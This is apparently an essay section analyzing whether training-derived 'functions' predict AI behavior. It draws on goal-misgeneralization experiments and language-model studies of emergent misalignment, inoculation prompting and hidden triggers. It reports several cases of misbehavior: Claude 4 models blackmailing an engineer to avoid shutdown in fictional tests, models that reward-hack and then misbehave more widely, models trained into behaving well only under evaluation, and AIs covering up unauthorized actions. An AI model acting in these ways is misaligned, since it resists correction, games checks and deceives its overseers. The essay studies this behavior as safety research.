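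If recent selection determines functions, as modern-history versions of the etiological theory hold, this is a problem for predicting behavior from functions. Training last rewarded the same thing in both agents, so they would presumably have the same function, but they generalize differently because of what one of them learned earlier. An etiologist who also counts the earlier stage can distinguish the two agents, but still needs S to predict how their behavior will differ.

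The method has 57 parameters, shared by all agents: 55 in S, one for τ and one for the starting value of w. Brown and Young compared it with a version that ignores the order of the training stages and a "memoryless" version that uses only the last stage. The table gives the average prediction loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what the agents did.

| Method | All the data | Training sequences held out of the fit | Fit to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
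|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 |
| Ignoring order | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 |
| Memoryless | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The method did almost as well on training sequences it had not seen as on those used to fit it. It also predicted the behavior of two-stage agents much better than guessing would, after being fit only to one-stage agents. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions considerably worse. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall, although order can matter a great deal when the two objects share a feature.

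The predictions could still be improved. A method that estimated the value of each feature separately for every agent, using that agent's own choices in the new mazes, had a loss of 0.1247. Estimating the value of every object separately lowered the loss to 0.0921. On the full data, latent policy gradients correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often in 87.71% of pairs that weren't close to a tie, compared with 77.28% for the memoryless version. When Brown and Young excluded the outcome of reaching neither object, the figure for latent policy gradients fell to 79.03%.

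Brown and Young used only one training algorithm, one network architecture and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for more complicated goals. They trained each agent with a single random seed. They think the many similar training sequences partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that repeating each sequence with different seeds would be worthwhile.

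The more important limitation for forecasting is that Brown and Young estimated S by watching agents in the new mazes. They could then predict the behavior of agents with other training histories, but they could not have worked out S from the reward alone. A developer with one large system and no similar ones to test would have trouble estimating it.

Their agents also had the opposite bias from those in the yellow-line maze. Shape generally influenced their choices more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. This may be because the two experiments used different networks and different pictures. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, green and blue objects each used a single color grid, whereas yellow uses two. Black had the weakest effect of any feature, probably because the maze walls were black too. In both experiments the agents' function was to reach an object with a particular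 color and shape, so the function can't explain why one set of agents mostly followed color and the other shape.

### Making the function a better guide

A developer who can't predict which proxy an agent will learn may still be able to train it not to learn one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyzes when this is possible. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly in it and still do badly on the true goal. In the corridor, these are the levels with the coin on the left.

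Its first theorem concerns training for high average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a proportion α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training produces a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may always pursue the proxy. The proof constructs a policy that does so. This policy loses no reward in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average. In the corridor with 2% of coins on the left, always going right averages 0.98, which is within ε of the best possible if ε is at least 0.02.

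The theorem establishes that goal misgeneralization is possible in these conditions, but the paper explicitly leaves inductive bias out of its model. The theorem is therefore consistent with the CoinRun result, in which training could still have produced an agent that just went right, but randomizing 2% of the coins was enough to prevent most of the failure.

The second theorem is about training for low worst-case regret, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Against an agent that always goes right, the adversary would choose only corridors with the coin on the left, where the agent gets nothing. The agent can reduce its worst-case regret only by learning to go to the coin. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average reward will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of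 the available levels, including any it meets after training. This version of the theorem assumes the agent can see everything relevant about the level it is in.

The experiments used three small grid worlds: a maze where a mouse searched for cheese that was usually in the corner, a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels led to goal misgeneralization in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent it. So CoinRun's 2% is not a general rule, and a developer can't predict the threshold from the function.

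The regret-based methods stored levels on which the agent seemed to do badly and trained it on those more often. In the corner maze, all of them prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The most flexible method also edited levels to make new ones. When the researchers gave it the true best score for every level, it was robust in all three environments at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

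The best possible score is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the highest score the agent has achieved so far. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where an agent seldom gets a high score by chance in a level with few chests. With estimated scores, the level-editing method did worse there than ordinary training. The other regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels became too rare, because they couldn't train the agent on levels they had never found.

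These results suggest that knowing what an agent was rewarded for can be enough to predict that it will get close to the best possible reward, even without knowing which cues it uses. This prediction from function is reasonable if training has put real pressure on the agent across all the levels it could later meet. That requires generating the unusual levels before deployment, and the reward must be correct in them. The results don't support the prediction for kinds of levels that the adversary couldn't have chosen.

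### Function or training history

All the successful predictions used information about what training had rewarded. An etiologist can fairly count this in favor of functions. Training levels contain many regularities, and knowing what earned reward helps us work out which behavior those regularities could have supported. Brown and Young's method couldn't make a prediction without the rewarded object, because that object determines the direction in which each stage of training moves the agent's values.

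But the experiments also varied other things while leaving the function the same, and the agents' behavior changed. The CoinRun experiment varied the proportion of coins in random places, and the experiment in small mazes with colored lines varied the random seed. Conversely, the mimic that copies a reinforcement learner perfectly would have a different function from the original on Butlin's account, but we should predict the same behavior from both.

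The etiologist could include more in the account of a function. A Normal explanation, in Millikan's sense, of the CoinRun agent's success in training would be that it ran to the right and the coin was at the right-hand end. Anyone who knew this could have predicted what would happen when the coin moved. But they would already have to know that the agent was running to the right and not following the coin, which its successes in training didn't show. They would need to test it in different levels, examine the network or know enough about its inductive biases to make a good guess. Once they had that information, adding that the agent's function was to get coins wouldn't improve the prediction.

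On the etiological theory, a system's history determines its functions. Someone who knew the complete history would therefore learn nothing new about the system's future behavior from being told its functions. The behavioral selection model makes its forecasts from the same kind of history without using the word "function".

A function can still be a useful summary for someone who doesn't have the complete history or has too much of it to read. How useful it is depends on what it leaves out. For the CoinRun agent, "its function is to get coins" summarizes 200 million steps of training but leaves out that every coin was on the right.

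## Language models trained in several stages

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for the same thing throughout training, but a language model's training objective changes between stages. Developers first pretrain the model on text, then train it to follow instructions, and many then reward it for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Every stage changes the same weights, and different stages can favor different outputs.

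If a user pastes in a child's geography homework, full of mistakes, that breaks off after "The capital of Australia is", the most likely next word is probably "Sydney", but people rating the answer would prefer "Canberra". Williams imagines a pretrained model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model could start from an accurate internal record of countries and capitals, then shift its answer away from the truth. After instruction training, the same record could help the model answer correctly. Whether the record then has a new function, its old one or both depends on how much of its history counts towards its function.

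### How recent the selection has to be

Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, from 1994, holds that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it, so old functions can lapse, as flying did for penguins' flippers. If instruction training kept the record of capitals because it led to true answers, the record's function is now to give true answers, and no longer to predict other people's mistakes. If the whole history counts, the record has both functions, and "Sydney" serves the function of predicting mistakes but not that of giving true answers.

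Parts of a model that the last stage of training left almost unchanged are a problem for the modern-history view. Suppose the last stage rewards only programming, and none of the tasks involves capital cities. That stage barely changes the weights that store the model's record of capitals. The record survives, but not because of anything it did during that stage, so on a strict reading of the view it no longer has a function.

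*The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* raises the same objection in biology. A trait may have lasted recently only because it had no variants to compete with, or because selection favored it for some other effect. The paper proposes that selection must have favored the trait for the effect in question at some point, perhaps far in the past. It adds a second condition, which the account's name suggests is that the trait has remained useful. A trait is useful to an organism when it helps the organism survive or reproduce, and a right answer about Canberra does nothing comparable for a model whose training is over. If people still ask the programming model about geography, its record of capitals is useful to them, and the record keeps its function on this account only if that kind of usefulness counts. Counting it brings back the artifact view.

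How strongly a feature's survival suggests that it served a purpose depends on the training method. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero, so weights that never help gradually shrink. A feature that survives a long stage of training with weight decay has probably been useful. RLHF, however, often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before that stage. This penalty preserves old habits whether or not they help, so a habit's survival is weak evidence that it served a purpose.

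The meaning of "recent" is also unclear once training stops. Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. If only training from the past few months counted, a released model would gradually lose its functions even though its weights hadn't changed. Counting back from the end of training avoids this problem. Biologists seldom need such a rule, because selection on organs such as the heart hasn't stopped.

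Selection among whole models can continue after the weights are frozen. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that AI companies test a model before deciding whether to release it, and change the training if they don't like the results. This resembles natural selection more closely than gradient descent does, because the company chooses among several different candidates, copies one onto many machines, and abandons the rest. Even a philosopher who thinks that functions require copying and competition could therefore accept that a released model has the function of doing whatever got it released.

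That function may not be one the company wanted. If developers keep seeing bad behavior in their tests, they may end up training the model on material very similar to the tests. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that this could give the model a drive to behave well in evaluations, or make it better at noticing them, and they think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training could have kept some of such a model's features because they helped it predict text, please raters or pass programming tests, while the company chose the whole model for how it behaved in evaluations.

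### Insecure code, with and without a reason

A very short final stage of training can change a model's behavior in situations that the stage didn't include. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user wanted help with a programming task, and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

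The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20%, rising to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a computer security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

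The teaching set makes it hard to predict behavior from function. Fine-tuning made the same code more probable in both cases. If we describe a function only by the output that training favored, both models acquired the function of writing insecure code, but only one of them went on to praise Nazis.

An etiologist can reply that the description left out the request. Training favored "insecure code for someone who didn't ask for it" in one case and "insecure code for a teacher who did" in the other. There is good reason to include this. Butlin, following Fred Dretske, treats what a system learns as producing an output selectively in response to an input, and the request is also in the formula for training. Fine-tuning of this kind tries to reduce

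L = −log pθ(y | x)

where x is the request, y is the reply in the example and pθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that reply. The two sets share every y but differ in x.

The difference in x affects how hard training pushes, so identical replies can change a model by different amounts. Suppose, as in the earlier example of jumping at a gap, that a single weight determines the probability p of insecure code, so the push on that weight is 1 − p. If, to use invented numbers, the model would write insecure code 5% of the time after an ordinary request and 80% of the time after a teacher's, the push is 0.95 after the ordinary request and 0.20 after the teacher's.

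So the etiologist can include the context, which does distinguish the two models but isn't enough to predict what the difference will lead to. Someone who learned that a model had been trained to slip flaws into people's code might expect it to do the same in spreadsheets, but would hardly expect it to recommend dangerous medicines. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching examples were harmless because they make sense without assuming that the assistant means harm. That explanation depends on what the model had learned in pretraining about people who mean harm, which is not part of the function that fine-tuning conferred.

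*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is even harder to predict. Tan and colleagues trained a model on questions about art, music and literature, paired with replies that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Because the replies simply answered questions about preferences, neither the output nor the context was harmful. The model still became misaligned to some degree on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" ill intent in the odd replies. That may be right, but they could propose this explanation only after seeing the result.

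### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In most of their experiments, Tan and colleagues change the context deliberately. They add an instruction to the training examples asking for the behavior they don't want the model to pick up, then remove the instruction when they test the model. They call this inoculation prompting. The prompt in the Gopher example changed what the model did without changing its weights, but an inoculation prompt also affects how training changes the weights.

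In their simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on correct answers to school mathematics problems, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Afterward it used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. But when each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish in the tests, though it still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model almost never used capitals but still often used Spanish. The replies in the training examples were the same in every case.

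The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the start of training examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and odd tastes. When tested without the instruction, all three kinds of model gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the same examples without it. They kept the narrow habits, so a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. An instruction stating that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

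Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The invented figures for the teacher's request work in the same way. To test the idea, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages. It first learned to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". It then trained on replies in capitalized Spanish, all beginning with one of the two names. "You are Bob" suppressed the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which the researchers couldn't explain.

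The name "Bob" could work this way only because of the earlier stage. Two models could be trained on the same replies and the same instruction in the final stage and still form different habits, because only one had previously learned that Bob speaks Spanish. They would have the same function on a modern-history account that counts only the final stage. Brown and Young similarly found that maze agents' earlier goals affected what they learned from later ones.

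Wichers and colleagues (2025) developed the technique at the same time in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, and used it against cheating on tasks, flattery, toxic language and reliance on misleading cues. They found that instructions that drew more of the unwanted behavior from the model before training tended to prevent more of it afterward. A developer can therefore predict roughly which instructions will work by measuring this before training, without knowing any functions. The relationship is noisy, though, and Anthropic reports in a summary that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

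These experiments used example replies, but the framing of a task can matter in reinforcement learning too. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in how a task is graded. The models went on to misbehave in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the reward still favored hacking. They also report that Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and that the instruction interrupts this association.

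### Misalignment behind a trigger

The models trained on the teaching examples were less harmless than they first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and, like Betley and colleagues, found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when they put each question inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the message alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

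This result gives the etiologist's reply some support, because the context of the original requests helps predict when the model will misbehave, though not what it will do. Training had favored insecure code for teachers, but when the model was asked about gender roles in a classroom context, one of its answers was that women belong in the kitchen.

It can also be hard to predict when a model will show a behavior it learned in training. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, a model trained on this set said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers when the researchers asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying,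 adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten almost never gave that name when tested without an instruction, but gave it nearly every time when the researchers restored the training instruction.

The models also showed the behavior at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If training had attached the behavior to a request for roleplay, an instruction forbidding roleplay should have prevented it. The models seem to have responded partly to the words themselves, much as some of the maze agents responded to the red or green component of a picture rather than to yellow itself. Describing the context by its meaning may therefore misidentify what affects the network. The effect varied greatly between random seeds, and a different inoculating instruction produced models that responded only to wording very close to it.

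In a further experiment, Dubiński and colleagues kept the task and its context the same but varied who wrote the training answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, always after an instruction to answer wrongly. GPT-4.1 itself wrote the answers in the first version, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, wrote them in the second. When the tests repeated the instruction, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time in the first version and 21.6% in the second. On any natural description, including the context, both models had the function of answering trivia wrongly when told to. The difference seems to depend on how closely the training answers matched what the model would have written anyway.

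Including reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the training instruction after training on wrong answers and the reasoning that led to them. The rate was 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning, and 18.4% in an earlier version whose training answers came from a model that had not reasoned. The reasoning probably helped by stating an innocent explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user wanted them.

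Further training can remove most of the problem but may leave some of it in contexts the new examples don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. The model still gave them 0.41% of the time when instructed to format its reply as a piece of Python code, about ten times the rate without that instruction. This result fits a modern-history account well, because the model nearly always did what its latest training favored, even in the context most likely to bring back the old behavior.

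That account fits the reward-hacking models much less well. MacDiarmid and colleagues later gave them safety training in conversations, which reduced misaligned behavior in similar conversations to zero. When the models worked as agents using tools, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests. Safety training was the latest stage in both settings, but its examples covered only conversations.

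Mixing good and bad examples in a single stage can also hide a problem. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations, GPT-4.1 behaved well in standard tests but gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when given the Python instruction. A developer who knew that the data included insecure code could think to test for this, but one who knew only that the model's function was "being a helpful assistant" would have no reason to.

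### Practice on the test and advice to others

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a gap of this kind in their safety training. In fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, whether the behavior had spread from other parts of training, or whether safety training had never covered situations like these. They now mostly favor the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had been conversation without tools, while in the tests the model could act on its own.

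The researchers think that in these unfamiliar situations the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, in which an AI might well resort to blackmail. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the name. Training an early version of the model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, also reduced the misbehavior.

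If this explanation is right, blackmail may succeed by the standard of pretraining, since it is a likely next event in such a story, but fail by the standard of safety training. A modern-history theorist could say that the relevant standard is the one that most recently shaped behavior *in that kind of situation*. For conversations that was safety training, but for dilemmas with tools it may still have been pretraining. This refinement is sensible, but a forecaster who uses it has to know which situations each stage covered, and would base the prediction mostly on that knowledge.

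Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the tests, using about 10,000 examples in which the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. This lowered the average rate of misaligned behavior on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But direct training did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which looked for bad behavior in other situations. Direct training is therefore risky, because the better test scores could lead developers to miss the misalignment that remains.

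A much smaller set of examples worked better. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no tools and nothing to gain, gave careful advice. Training on them matched the best result from direct practice on the tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best overall in the separate audit.

Someone forecasting from function would probably have ranked these methods the other way round. Direct practice favored refusing temptations like the ones in the tests, whereas the other set favored giving people good advice. An etiologist could say that the advice examples gave the model the function of reasoning well about ethics, which is useful in both situations. There is some evidence for this. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude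 should behave, the rate went back up to 19%. So the quality of the advice mattered, not just its subject. But "reasoning well about ethics" became the obvious description only after the method worked, and it could easily have been applied to examples of an assistant resisting blackmail too.

If principles carry over better than examples, as hypothesized, then teaching the model about its constitution should also help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on how the documents they had been trained on beforehand described their intended behavior.

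OpenAI has had less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in situations close to the ones described. This effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not extend to more realistic tests. Training on documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference in those tests either. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that the effects of an early stage of training can't be relied on to last.

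Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios, directing cyberattacks at real people and systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents alone don't show which part of training was at fault, and Lindsey sees a growing need to investigate their causes and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments used older models and mostly concerned one family of tests. The advice examples are good evidence that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

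### Misgeneralized goals and flawed training

Some of these models may show goal misgeneralization, but others learned from examples or rewards that were already wrong by the standard of a developer who wants a helpful assistant. The table separates the two groups.

| Case | Did training favor what such a developer would want? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody requested | No | Flawed examples, whose effects then spread |
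| Insecure code for teaching | Yes | Possibly goal misgeneralization |
| Odd tastes in art and music | Nothing harmful in the examples | Possibly goal misgeneralization |
| Reward hacking | No | Flawed reward, whose effects then spread |
| Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas | Apparently, but mostly in conversations | Goal misgeneralization |

Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming. The wider misbehavior that follows is harder to classify, because training did not reward it. Shah and colleagues' definition compares a model's behavior with the goal that training selected for. Here that goal was to exploit the grader, so a model that generalized *correctly* would cheat wherever it could and otherwise behave normally. It seems perverse to call lying or sabotage a failure to pursue that goal. It is clearer to say that the reward was flawed and that its effects spread further than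 anyone would have guessed from the reward alone.

The teaching examples are a better candidate, because the assistant gave people what they had asked for, and for a good reason. But it is unclear whether the model acquired a goal at all. A model that gives bad answers to 7% of questions about a class, and fine ones to the rest, is not obviously pursuing a goal. The same is true of the model with odd tastes.

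The Claude 4 models fit the definition best, provided Kutasov and colleagues are right that training did not reward the behavior. In the tests, the models competently used their tools to do something their safety training was meant to prevent. But they acquired the behavior differently from the CoinRun agent, which learned to run right because running right earned points. Blackmail was never a way to do well in the conversations that made up Claude's safety training. It was apparently left over from pretraining, in a kind of situation the later stages hadn't covered.
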